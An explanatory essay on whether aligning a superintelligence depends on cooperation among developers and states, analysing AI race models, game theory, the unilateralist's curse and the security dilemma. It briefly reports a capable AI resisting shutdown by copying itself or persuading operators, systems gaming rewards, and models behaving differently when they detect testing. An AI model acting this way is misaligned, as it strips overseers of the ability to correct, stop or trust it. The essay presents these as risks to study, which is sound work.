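# Is aligning a superintelligence a problem of human cooperation?

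## What does it mean to call alignment a problem of human cooperation?

AI alignment means making an artificial intelligence system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note that people often frame alignment as a technical problem in computer science. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the best humans in every kind of thinking.) Another view is that the outcome also depends on people outside the laboratory, because when several companies and governments try to build very powerful AI at once, each may have to choose between taking care and staying ahead. The strongest version of this view is that humans will lose control of a superintelligence unless those who could build one cooperate.

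A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that it might be as far above humans as humans are above frogs or fieldmice. The most likely builders are the frontier developers, the companies or state projects that build the most capable AI systems of their time.

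Control is the ability of humans to direct, correct or stop an AI system. People can keep control of a badly aligned system as long as they can switch it off, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that this fallback would work against a superintelligence. A system that is switched off can pursue hardly any goal, so a capable one would have reason to resist. It could copy itself across the internet or persuade its operators to leave it on. If this argument is right, the developer has to align the system before it becomes too capable for people to control.

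Alignment is hard because developers train these systems instead of programming their behaviour directly. In reinforcement learning, a central training method, the developer rewards behaviour that looks good, and training strengthens whatever produced it. A system can learn to earn the reward in ways the developer didn't intend. It can also behave well for unknown reasons, since many different goals lead to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour afterwards. Today's leading systems can often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes behave differently when they do.

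A careful developer therefore has to look for faults that do not appear in ordinary use, which takes time. A developer without rivals can take as long as it needs, but one whose rivals are three months behind can take only three months without losing its lead, unless the rivals agree to wait too.

### Which alignment problem?

The word "alignment" has several meanings, and the argument about cooperation fits some better than others. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three. "Task reliability" means that a system does the job its user gave it, following instructions and not inventing facts. "Social judiciousness" means that a system, once in use, does not make society worse, for example by spreading misinformation, even if it works exactly as its maker wished. "Takeover avoidance" means that a very capable system does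 not pursue harmful goals of its own beyond human control. The phrase "AI alignment" first appeared around 2016 in research on takeover, and academics and companies later extended it to the other two.

These aims can conflict. A system that invents fewer facts is more reliable and less likely to mislead the public. A researcher who fears takeover sees the same improvement as a gain in competence, which could be dangerous without an accompanying safeguard. Grietzer (2024) counted six problems that go by the name "alignment" and argued that anyone who treats one as central is relying on an unstated theory of how the others depend on it.

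Cooperation matters least for making AI reliable at its tasks. Customers notice when a product fails them, so competition pushes developers to improve it. The cooperation argument addresses the danger of an AI takeover, which would also harm people who never bought the product and might leave no chance to fix the next version. Preventing a takeover would not guarantee a good outcome for humanity, because a superintelligence that faithfully served a tyrant would still be aligned with its user.

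### The argument, premise by premise

The case for cooperation has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Cost: building a superintelligence that humans can control takes more time, or sacrifices more performance, than building one they cannot control.
2. Competition: developers compete, so a developer that pays this cost alone falls behind.
3. Harm: one uncontrolled superintelligence could harm everyone, wherever its developer happens to be.

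Conclusion: without cooperation, someone will build an uncontrolled superintelligence.

According to Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, a careful company pays for better data, testing, studies of a system's social effects and sometimes new research to make the system safe. It also delays releases and may give up performance, as a maker of self-driving cars does by capping their speed. Researchers usually call this burden the alignment tax, and they can estimate it by building similar systems with and without a safety measure and comparing the results. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* gives a mild example, in which AI systems run 10% slower. Many developers could probably bear that without an agreement.

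The tax may not be so light for a superintelligence, since results from weaker systems may not carry over. Specialists also disagree about the current evidence. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British state research agency, cut an estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. But the article concludes that some of the biggest problems remain far from solved.

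The competition premise is easier to test, because researchers can watch people and companies compete. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, and fear of falling behind helped to explain the unsafe choices. The conduct of real companies is even better evidence, since they have far more at stake than participants in an experiment. Researchers should also test whether being first is an advantage. Askell and colleagues concede that it often is not, because latecomers can build on the leader's research and learn from the leader's mistakes.

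They also ask why drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety, even though they too compete to be first to market. Their most plausible answer is that regulators, courts and customers make those companies pay for failures. Competition erodes safety most where the harm falls on outsiders and the developer doesn't have to pay for it. A study of the competition premise must therefore examine law and liability as well as rivalry.

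Nobody can safely test the harm premise directly. Rendall and colleagues point to recent incidents in which AI systems knowingly broke rules in pursuit of reward. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The incidents are evidence that training can produce the kind of failure the argument depends on, even in systems well short of superintelligence, while the survey shows only what researchers believe. Whether a single uncontrolled system could harm everyone also depends on how well defenders with powerful AI of their own could contain it.

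Even if all three premises are true, they do not establish the conclusion on their own. A developer with a two-year lead could spend one of those years on safety and still finish first. If every developer that matters worked within one country, its government could require them all to take care. The harm premise is also in tension with the competition premise, because a developer that expects to perish with everyone else has a selfish reason to slow down, though formal models of races suggest why that reason may not be enough. The argument is strongest when no developer has a large lead and the leading developers answer to different governments.

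### A strong claim and a weak claim

People draw two claims from this argument. The strong claim is that control of a superintelligence will fail, or almost certainly fail, unless developers and governments cooperate. The weak claim is that cooperation makes control more likely but is not strictly necessary.

The two claims need different evidence. One credible way to control a superintelligence without cooperation, such as a cheap technical solution that every developer would want to use, would refute the strong claim but not the weak one. Refuting the weak claim requires showing that cooperation would change nothing or would make matters worse, perhaps by holding back careful developers while careless ones carried on in secret. Neither claim implies that cooperation is sufficient, because developers could cooperate perfectly and still fail to discover how to align a superintelligence.

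### Who would cooperate, and on what?

Cooperation can take place within a company, between companies or between states. Within a company, safety researchers and product teams compete for computing power and may want different release dates. OpenAI promised a fifth of its secured computing power to a team working on aligning superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a press report that it broke the promise, and it disbanded the team in 2024. An agreement between two companies is unreliable if either cannot keep its promises to its own staff.

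Askell and colleagues have in mind a kind of cooperation in which companies agree on an acceptable level of investment in safety but still compete over research and products. Their examples include the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear plant operators inspect one another and share good practice. States have further tools, which Dafoe (2018) ranks in *AI Governance* by how explicit and formal they are, from unwritten norms through agreements and treaties to permanent institutions with the power to check compliance.

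What the parties cooperate on matters as much as who they are. Sharing safety work requires the least of them. A developer that publishes a method for detecting hidden goals lowers the alignment tax for everyone, and it gives up little unless the method also helps rivals build more capable systems. Slowing down, or pacing, requires more, because a party that keeps its word can lose its position to one that cheats. A pause is the extreme form of pacing. An agreement not to build a superintelligence at all also requires the parties to give up its benefits, and it must bind newcomers who can join the race later. Someone can consistently favour shared safety research between companies and oppose a ban between states, so we learn very little about a person's position from a general endorsement of "cooperation".

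### Two games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two simple models of the developers' situation. Both can describe a collective-action problem, in which parties acting in their own interests produce a result that they all like less than one they could reach by cooperating.

The prisoner's dilemma is the bleaker model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the payoffs below to represent how people who favour racing to AGI think. In each cell, A's payoff comes before B's, and higher numbers are better.

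| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to B. They both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies where neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

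The stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can bring down a stag together or catch a hare alone. Suppose that racing alone is worth less than in the first table, because a lone racer may also lose control of what it builds, and that mutual racing is riskier still:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A does best by holding back if B holds back, and by racing if B races. There are two equilibria, one good and one bad, and which one the players reach depends on trust. Askell and colleagues say that a player should cooperate when the expected payoff of cooperating exceeds that of defecting. If p is A's estimate of the probability that B holds back, then holding back is worth 3p to A, and racing is worth 2p + 1(1 − p), or p + 1. A should therefore hold back if p is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation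 compares 3p with 4p + 2(1 − p), so holding back would be better only if p exceeded 2. Since a probability can't exceed 1, A should race however much it trusts B.

The games therefore call for different remedies. In a stag hunt, credible information about a rival's intentions may be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, someone has to change the payoffs, for instance with penalties. Repetition helps because a player who expects to meet the same rival again has a reputation to protect. Askell and colleagues note that a repeated prisoner's dilemma can come to resemble a stag hunt, but they add that very rapid progress in AI would make the race more like a game played once.

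Which payoff table fits depends on what the developers believe about danger and reward. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that supporters of racing have the payoffs wrong. They lower the payoff of mutual racing from 2 to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, and that of racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner may not gain lasting dominance. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. With their numbers, however, racing still ties with holding back against a rival that holds back, and does better against a rival that races. They ask readers to trust the order of the payoffs more than their size, but the tie is part of that order. The game would become a true stag hunt only if the payoff of racing alone fell below 3.

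### How the idea developed

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied much of the vocabulary, including "decisive strategic advantage", a lead great enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. Developers who believe such a lead is possible have a strong reason to want to be first. The book also argued that a superintelligence might pursue goals its makers never intended, so the winner of the race might not keep the advantage. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, Dafoe named the book as the most notable product of early thinking about superintelligence at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where a group on AI governance later formed.

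*Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) describes a general problem of competition, the "multipolar trap", in which competitors sacrifice something they value to gain an edge. Once all of them have made the sacrifice, their ranking is unchanged and everyone is worse off. Spare resources, physical limits and coordination keep such traps in check, but Alexander expected technology to weaken all three. He hoped for a superintelligence with human values and enough power to end the competition. Aligned AI would then solve humans' failure to coordinate. In the later cooperation argument, which is nearly the reverse, humans must coordinate first if they are to get aligned AI.

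By 2018 the idea had become a research programme. Dafoe separated AI safety, which studies how to build AI, from AI governance, which studies the institutions and circumstances in which people build and use it. He wrote that the right institutions were "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing with the extreme risks of AI, and that without them it might take "a technical miracle" to come through safely. This is close to the strong claim, but Dafoe's "institutions" include much more than agreements between rivals, and the risks he had in mind include totalitarian rule and nuclear war as well as misaligned AI.

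Five years later, a frontier developer made a similar case. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, called for some coordination among the leading projects. Governments might create a joint project, or the developers might agree to limit how fast AI capabilities grow each year. The three also expected the world to need a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, to inspect the largest AI efforts. They treated cooperation as necessary but not sufficient, since they listed the technical ability to make a superintelligence safe as a separate need and called it an open research question.

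They did not call for a ban. They wrote that stopping the creation of superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. The argument deserves an answer on its merits, but their company was building the technology and stood to gain from continuing.

### A different human problem

*AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, is about human supervision of AI, although its title seems to call alignment a problem of cooperation. People select training data, say which answers they prefer, audit finished systems and monitor them in use, so the quality of alignment depends on the quality of human judgement at every stage. The paper identifies five bottlenecks: judgement is biased and shifts with context, people disagree about values, their attention is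 limited, they reason poorly about what would have happened otherwise, and they cannot verify work that exceeds their expertise. It proposes research in the cognitive and social sciences to make human oversight more reliable.

All of this would remain true if there were only one AI developer on Earth, so the paper doesn't directly support either the strong claim or the weak claim. It lends some support to the cost premise, because better supervision takes research and skilled people's time, and a developer in a hurry may skimp on both. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) also denies that alignment is merely technical. It treats humans and AI systems as economists treat an employer and an employee, whose interests diverge when the instructions are faulty or when one side knows things the other does not. This reason doesn't involve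 rivalry between developers either.

Cooperation among AI agents is a separate question from cooperation among the people who build them. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that systems that each do exactly what their users want can still fail collectively, as when rival booking agents fill restaurants with reservations nobody will use and leave the tables empty.

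## Why might developers who fear the same disaster race anyway?

Economists and AI researchers have built models to work out when fear of a shared disaster is strong enough to prevent a race. In the simplest of them, each developer decides only once how much effort to put into safety. In most of these models, the developers still race because they share the harm of a disaster but compete for the prize of finishing first.

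### Buying safety in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability c between 0 and a maximum µ (mu), then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the losers' precautions.

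A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team dislikes a rival's win. The team doesn't care who succeeds if e = 0, while a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster if e = 1.

Suppose two teams, A and B, both know that A's capability exceeds B's by 0.3, and enmity is 0.5. If A chooses complete safety, B can win by setting its own safety just below 0.7. B's payoff would then be almost 0.7, whereas letting A win would give it only 0.5. B would therefore choose the lower safety level, so A has to lower its own safety to stay ahead.

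B gives up when winning is no better for it than losing. If A's safety is s, B must lower its own to s − 0.3 to win, so winning is worth s − 0.3 to B. Losing is worth 0.5s. The two are equal when s is 0.6, so A settles at that level, and the race ends in disaster 40% of the time.

By the same reasoning, when two teams know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity rises from 0.5 to 1 in the example, A's safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. If A's lead grows to 0.5 while enmity stays at 0.5, A can choose complete safety.

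All this risk benefits neither team. If both had chosen complete safety, A would still have won, and A would have got 1 and B 0.5. In the race they get 0.6 and 0.3. Both fear the disaster and would gain from an agreement, but without one A can't be as careful as it would like, because B could overtake it by being less careful.

### More teams and better information

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own. The last case is the easiest to work out. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth e × s to the team, so the cut gains it e × s × x/µ. But the cut also raises the risk of disaster by x if the team wins. With n teams, it wins one time in n, so its expected loss is x/n. The gain equals the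 loss when s = µ/(e × n).

With µ = 2 and e = 1, two ignorant teams choose complete safety, but five choose a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. Each of the five expects to win only one time in five, so it has less reason to worry about the quality of its own AI, while cutting safety improves its chance of winning as much as it would with two teams.

The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

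| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing how capable the teams are makes the race more dangerous for two reasons. A team that knows it is weak will rarely win without skimping on safety, so it has little to lose by taking the risk. And when teams can see one another's capabilities, a leader with a close rival has to reduce its own safety precautions to stay ahead.

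Extra teams and public knowledge of capabilities don't always raise the risk. When µ is large, talent and resources matter much more than cutting corners, and extra teams can reduce the risk if each knows only its own capability. With µ = 5 and enmity 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1% with five, because only weak teams cut corners and the strongest of five is rarely weak. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when both µ and enmity are low.

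The ignorance in the first column fairly described AI research in 2013. As Armstrong and colleagues remarked, people then knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Companies that compare their models on public tests are much closer to the last column.

### When luck matters

In that model the best score always wins, however small the lead. Real research depends partly on luck, and *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. In its model, decisiveness measures how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. A state whose score is 0.2 ahead wins 55% of the time when decisiveness is 1, 77% when it is 6 and 98% when it is 20.

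More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety greatly improves a state's odds of winning. Decisiveness also affects whether rivals should know each other's capabilities. If two states learn that they are far apart, they compete less, but if they learn that they are close, they cut safety. In an example with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is riskier than secrecy when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that level, secrecy is riskier, because a state with a close rival gains too little from cutting safety. Armstrong and colleagues had in effect assumed infinite decisiveness, which is why public knowledge looked so dangerous in their model.

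Whether AI developers should reveal their progress to rivals depends partly on how decisive the race is, which Emery-Xu and colleagues concede is hard to measure. They suggest that people treat a race as more decisive once they are confident they know how to win it. Around 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. As the uncertainty shrank, the United States spent far more on the bomb and kept its results secret.

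The missile race of the 1950s shows how secrecy can lead a state to race hard against a lead that doesn't exist. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. The United States built quickly in response, then learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had 4 such missiles to its own 40. By 1965 the United States had more than a thousand. The example was chosen to fit the model, and it concerns the size of an arsenal more than the safety of a new technology.

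Emery-Xu and colleagues also model a race in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster too. Each state then bears the full burden of its own precautions but controls only part of the risk, so both take less care. If enmity is 0.9, neither state knows its own or its rival's capabilities, and both matter equally for safety, each chooses about 55% of the safety it would choose if only the winner mattered. This may be the more realistic case for AI, since the loser's system could also escape control.

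### Splitting the industry among more firms

In the Armstrong model, each additional team brings its own talent and resources to the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead keeps the industry's total resources fixed and divides them among more firms. Each firm splits its share between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, each puts a larger proportion into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

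They also find that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of competing firms is below a critical level. Above that level, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms race anyway. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. On this account, a chief executive can sincerely warn of catastrophe and call for regulation while spending billions on the race.

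When there are fewer firms than the critical number, giving each one more resources makes a catastrophe less likely, because they can pursue both speed and safety. Above that number, extra resources make a catastrophe more likely. A limit on computing power could therefore make a concentrated industry less safe.

These firms have two reasons to go too fast. Each wants the prize, and each ignores the harm its speed does to the others. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate these reasons in an example with three labs. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce the cumulative hazard, which adds up the risk from every month, before a lab will accept the delay.

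If the labs decided together, their threshold for accepting the delay would be a 0.0025 reduction in the cumulative hazard. A lab that decides alone ignores the losses of the other two, which triples the threshold to 0.0075. The contest for the prize raises it to 0.083, 33 times the joint threshold. Three racing labs would take 18 months to get through the most dangerous period, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they still decided separately but without the contest, they would take 55 months, with a 12% chance. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months, with a 6% chance.

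In Gan's model, the contest for the prize accounts for 91% of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule if the contest is removed first. Its share falls to 39% if each lab first takes full account of the harm from its own research. The two causes reinforce each other, because a lab that ignores two thirds of the harm will go faster for any given prize. The figures also depend on Gan's assumptions, so they don't establish that the prize explains nearly all real racing. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the forecasters of the AI Futures Project, and set the strength of the contest so that the labs would put half their computing power into capability research.

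The chance of catastrophe in this model also rises with the number of racing labs, from 53% with two to 81% with four. Gan finds that the labs would slow to the jointly preferred pace if every lab immediately published its capability research, since nobody could then get ahead. This differs from only revealing who is in the lead, and it would be hard to achieve because labs keep some findings private, publish others late and have foreign rivals who can read what they publish.

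### What would make cooperation stable?

Askell and colleagues name five factors that make cooperation more attractive to a self-interested company:

- High trust: it is more confident that the others will cooperate.
- Shared upside: it gains more if everyone cooperates.
- Low exposure: it loses less if it cooperates and the others don't.
- Low advantage: it gains less by defecting while the others cooperate.
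- Shared downside: it loses more if everyone defects.

These factors are not interchangeable. Take the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, where trust alone could not help. Now suppose that customers desert any company that is less careful than its rival, and that this cuts a lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2.5. Only the advantage of defecting has changed:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
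| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2.5 |
| A races | 2.5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A now does better by holding back too, so mutual restraint has become an equilibrium. Mutual racing is still one. If B holds back with probability p, A expects 3p from holding back and 2.5p + 2(1 − p) from racing, so it should hold back only if p is above 0.8, which requires a lot of trust in a competitor. If mutual racing were also worth 1 instead of 2, the threshold would fall to two thirds.

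Fear of a shared disaster, by itself, turns the original dilemma into a different game. Suppose the payoff of mutual racing falls from 2 to −1 and the other payoffs stay the same. A now prefers to hold back if B races, since 0 is better than −1, but still prefers to race if B holds back, since 4 is better than 3. Game theorists call this game "chicken", after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. Each company wants the other to give way, and in both stable outcomes one company races alone. Askell and colleagues note that in games of this kind, the more a player trusts its rival to cooperate, the less inclined it is to cooperate itself, because it can safely exploit a rival that is sure to give way.

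Fear of disaster is therefore not enough to make all the developers hold back. Someone also has to reduce the reward for racing while others hold back, or increase the reward for restraint.

A developer can also reduce what its rivals stand to lose. In 2018 OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project with suitable values that came close to AGI first. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the Armstrong model to include a pledge by developers to share exceptionally large profits. Such a pledge makes losing to a rival less bad, which in the model lowers enmity and gives developers less reason to cut corners. It works only if the losers believe that the winner will still share its profits after winning.

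### One mistaken judgement is enough

A group of developers can cause a disaster even if none of them cares about winning. Suppose each of N developers would refuse to build a system it knew to be unsafe, and each judges the system independently. If the system is unsafe and each developer has a probability p of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that all of them judge it correctly is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one builds it is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

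If each of five developers independently has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to build a dangerous system, the chance that all five refuse is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one builds it is about 41%. With ten developers, that chance rises to about 65%. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. The developer that goes ahead will tend to be the one that most underestimated the danger, even if its intentions are good.

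Racing makes the curse worse if it leaves less time for testing. If haste doubled each developer's error rate to 20%, the chance that at least one of the five would go ahead would rise to 67%.

The formula depends heavily on the assumption that developers' judgements are independent. Developers read the same research and use similar tests, so they may all be right or wrong together. If their judgements always agreed, the risk would be 10% however many developers there were. Real developers presumably fall somewhere between independence and complete agreement.

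A shared decision would also help. If the five agreed to build only when at least three judged the system safe, an unsafe one would be built less than 1% of the time, assuming independent errors. However, three overly cautious developers could block a safe system. Even developers with no commercial rivalry would have this reason to cooperate, but each would have to accept being outvoted.

### The security dilemma

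States can end up in an arms race even if each wants only to be safe. When one state arms to protect itself, its neighbours feel threatened and arm in response, and all of them may end up less secure. John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" for this in 1950, and Robert Jervis analysed it in 1978. As Dasdan explains in *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2026), Jervis treated it sometimes as a prisoner's dilemma and sometimes as a stag hunt.

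AI seems well suited to producing the dilemma, because the same data centre can train a system to defend computer networks or to attack them. A state that sees its rival building a data centre can't tell whether it is for defence or attack, and the rival can't easily prove that its aims are peaceful. Similar uncertainty contributed to the development of the atomic bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues recall Albert Einstein's later statement that he would have done nothing for the American bomb had he known that the Germans would fail to build theirs.

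The stakes may distort officials' judgement of risk. Rendall and colleagues suggest that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind a rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a state has a reason to start a preventive war if it expects AGI to give its enemy complete dominance. Even a careful, well-run AI project could therefore provoke a disaster.

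But a security dilemma between states is not inevitable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no race to AGI was yet under way. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries and leading laboratories, and developers had released many of the best models for anyone to download. They warned that a country could start the race it feared by convincing its rival that racing was necessary. Their evidence is more about governments than companies, which were already competing hard, and it could go out of date quickly. The warning would still apply, because a security dilemma depends on what each side believes about the other.

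### Is it an arms race at all?

Most of the models also assume a finish line and a prize for crossing it first. Askell and colleagues point out that AI development might instead be a perpetual contest to stay ahead. Companies would still want to move fast, especially if they were closely matched, but falling behind for a year would not put them out of the contest.

Theft could also make victory short-lived. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies could not at the time prevent a determined state from stealing their models. Observers generally put the companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale. If the loser can copy the winner's system, winning is worth less and there is less reason to race. But theft also shrinks the leader's lead, and in the Armstrong model a small lead forces the leader to cut corners.

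The Armstrong model also simplifies by assuming that developers choose only once. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) notes that this leaves out what rivals could learn by watching one another and adjusting over time.

A more basic objection is that winning an unsafe race is worth nothing. The researcher Katja Grace has argued for years that the AI race need not be a prisoner's dilemma, since a winner who loses control of its AI dies with everyone else. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* formalizes the objection. Suppose winning with a safe AI is worth 1, losing to a rival's safe AI is worth −1, and a disaster is worth −9 to both sides. If nobody builds, both get 0. Whoever wins has a 20% chance of losing control.

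A lone builder then expects 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−9), which is −1. Its rival expects 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−9), or −2.6. If both build, each is equally likely to win, so the gains and losses from a safe AI cancel out and only the risk of disaster remains, worth −1.8:

| | B pauses | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0, 0 | −2.6, −1 |
| A builds | −1, −2.6 | −1.8, −1.8 |

This is a stag hunt, in which A should pause if B pauses and build if B builds. In general, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when the chance of disaster exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the loss in a disaster. The threshold is 10% if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The post is a reply to the writer Hunter Ash, who held that a treaty could work only if the chance of disaster was well above 50%. That would be true only if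 a disaster were no worse than winning is good.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that a catastrophe that harms everyone equally doesn't deter anyone from racing. This seems to contradict the earlier conclusion, but the payoff table shows how both can be right. When B builds, A faces the same −1.8 from disaster whether it builds or pauses, so only the contest affects A's decision. When B pauses, there is a risk of disaster only if A builds. So a shared disaster deters a developer only if that developer believes its rivals might also pause.

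The Armstrong model also counts an unsafe victory as worth nothing. Its teams choose certain disaster only when they are exactly level. Otherwise, they give up some safety for a better chance of winning, until the added risk cancels the benefit. Grace's objection is therefore strong against the idea that a rational developer would race to near-certain death, but weaker against the idea that it would accept a 40% risk.

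The stag hunt may understate the case for restraint because it leaves out the possibility that competition makes the winner's AI more dangerous. If a race between two builders raised the chance of disaster from 20% to 30%, each would get a payoff of −2.7. A would then do slightly better to pause and let B build alone, for a payoff of −2.6.

One commenter on the post pointed out that a powerful person might value victory far more than these numbers imply, because a superintelligence built soon could save them from dying of old age. Leaders also disagree about the risk. According to the post, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have put the chance of disaster at 10% or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is not zero.

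Disagreement about the risk can be enough to bring back the race. In one example, winning is worth 1 and a disaster is worth −9, and one developer puts the chance of disaster at 5% while the other puts it at 20%. The optimist expects to gain by building even if its rival pauses, so it builds. The pessimist would have paused if its rival were cautious, but it now expects −1.8 from building and −2.6 from pausing, so it builds too.

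## When would rivals slow down without being forced to?

In most of the games in the previous section, each developer chooses once, before it knows what its rivals will do. Real developers can watch one another and change speed. *Racing to Ruin* recounts that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Hassabis said he thought so. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Some economists have since asked whether developers need such an agreement. In their models, rivals who can see and respond to each other's moves sometimes slow down purely out of self-interest.

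### A race in which rivals can react

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed) and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the total of its past progress. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle at the time. It rises at a constant speed g, which is slower than full speed.

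No disaster can strike while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once either is above it, a disaster can strike at any moment and end both firms' profits for good. The hazard, or rate at which disasters strike, depends on how far the more capable firm is above the threshold, not on the other firm's position.

Until then, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profits of e^(αA − βB). Its own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. The firms care only about their own profits, and they discount future profits at rate r. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to slow down if they also counted the harm to society.

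Suppose that time is in years, α = 0.5, β = 0.3, g = 0.5 and r = 0.3, and that the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. Both firms start exactly on the threshold. If both advance only as fast as the threshold, their profits grow at a rate of g(α − β), or 0.1 a year, without risk. Each firm's future profits are then worth 1/(r − g(α − β)), or 5, times its current annual profit.

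If both race, profits grow by 0.2 a year but a disaster could end them at any time, so they are worth 1/(0.1 + hazard). With a hazard of 0.05, or about a 5% chance of disaster each year, racing is worth 6.7 and both firms prefer it. With a hazard of 0.15, or about 14% a year, it is worth only 4 and both would rather pace.

That preference would not help them if they had to choose once and for all. A firm that raced while its rival paced forever would get 10 at the higher hazard. The rival would get 2, because it would lose business and still face the danger that the racer created:

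| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 5, 5 | 2, 10 |
| A races | 10, 2 | 4, 4 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. But if B sees A speed up, it can speed up too before A has gained a real lead. A can then expect about 4 from racing instead of 10, so it does better to keep pacing for 5. The prospect of a race is enough to keep both firms pacing, without a contract or a regulator.

### When is self-interest enough?

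Fudenberg and Koh find two cutoffs that separate three cases:

| Hazard | Hazard in the example | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.1 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | 0.1 to 0.25 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 0.25 | Pacing, but not racing whatever happens |

If the hazard changes with distance above the threshold, they use an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make a joint race from the threshold worth the same.

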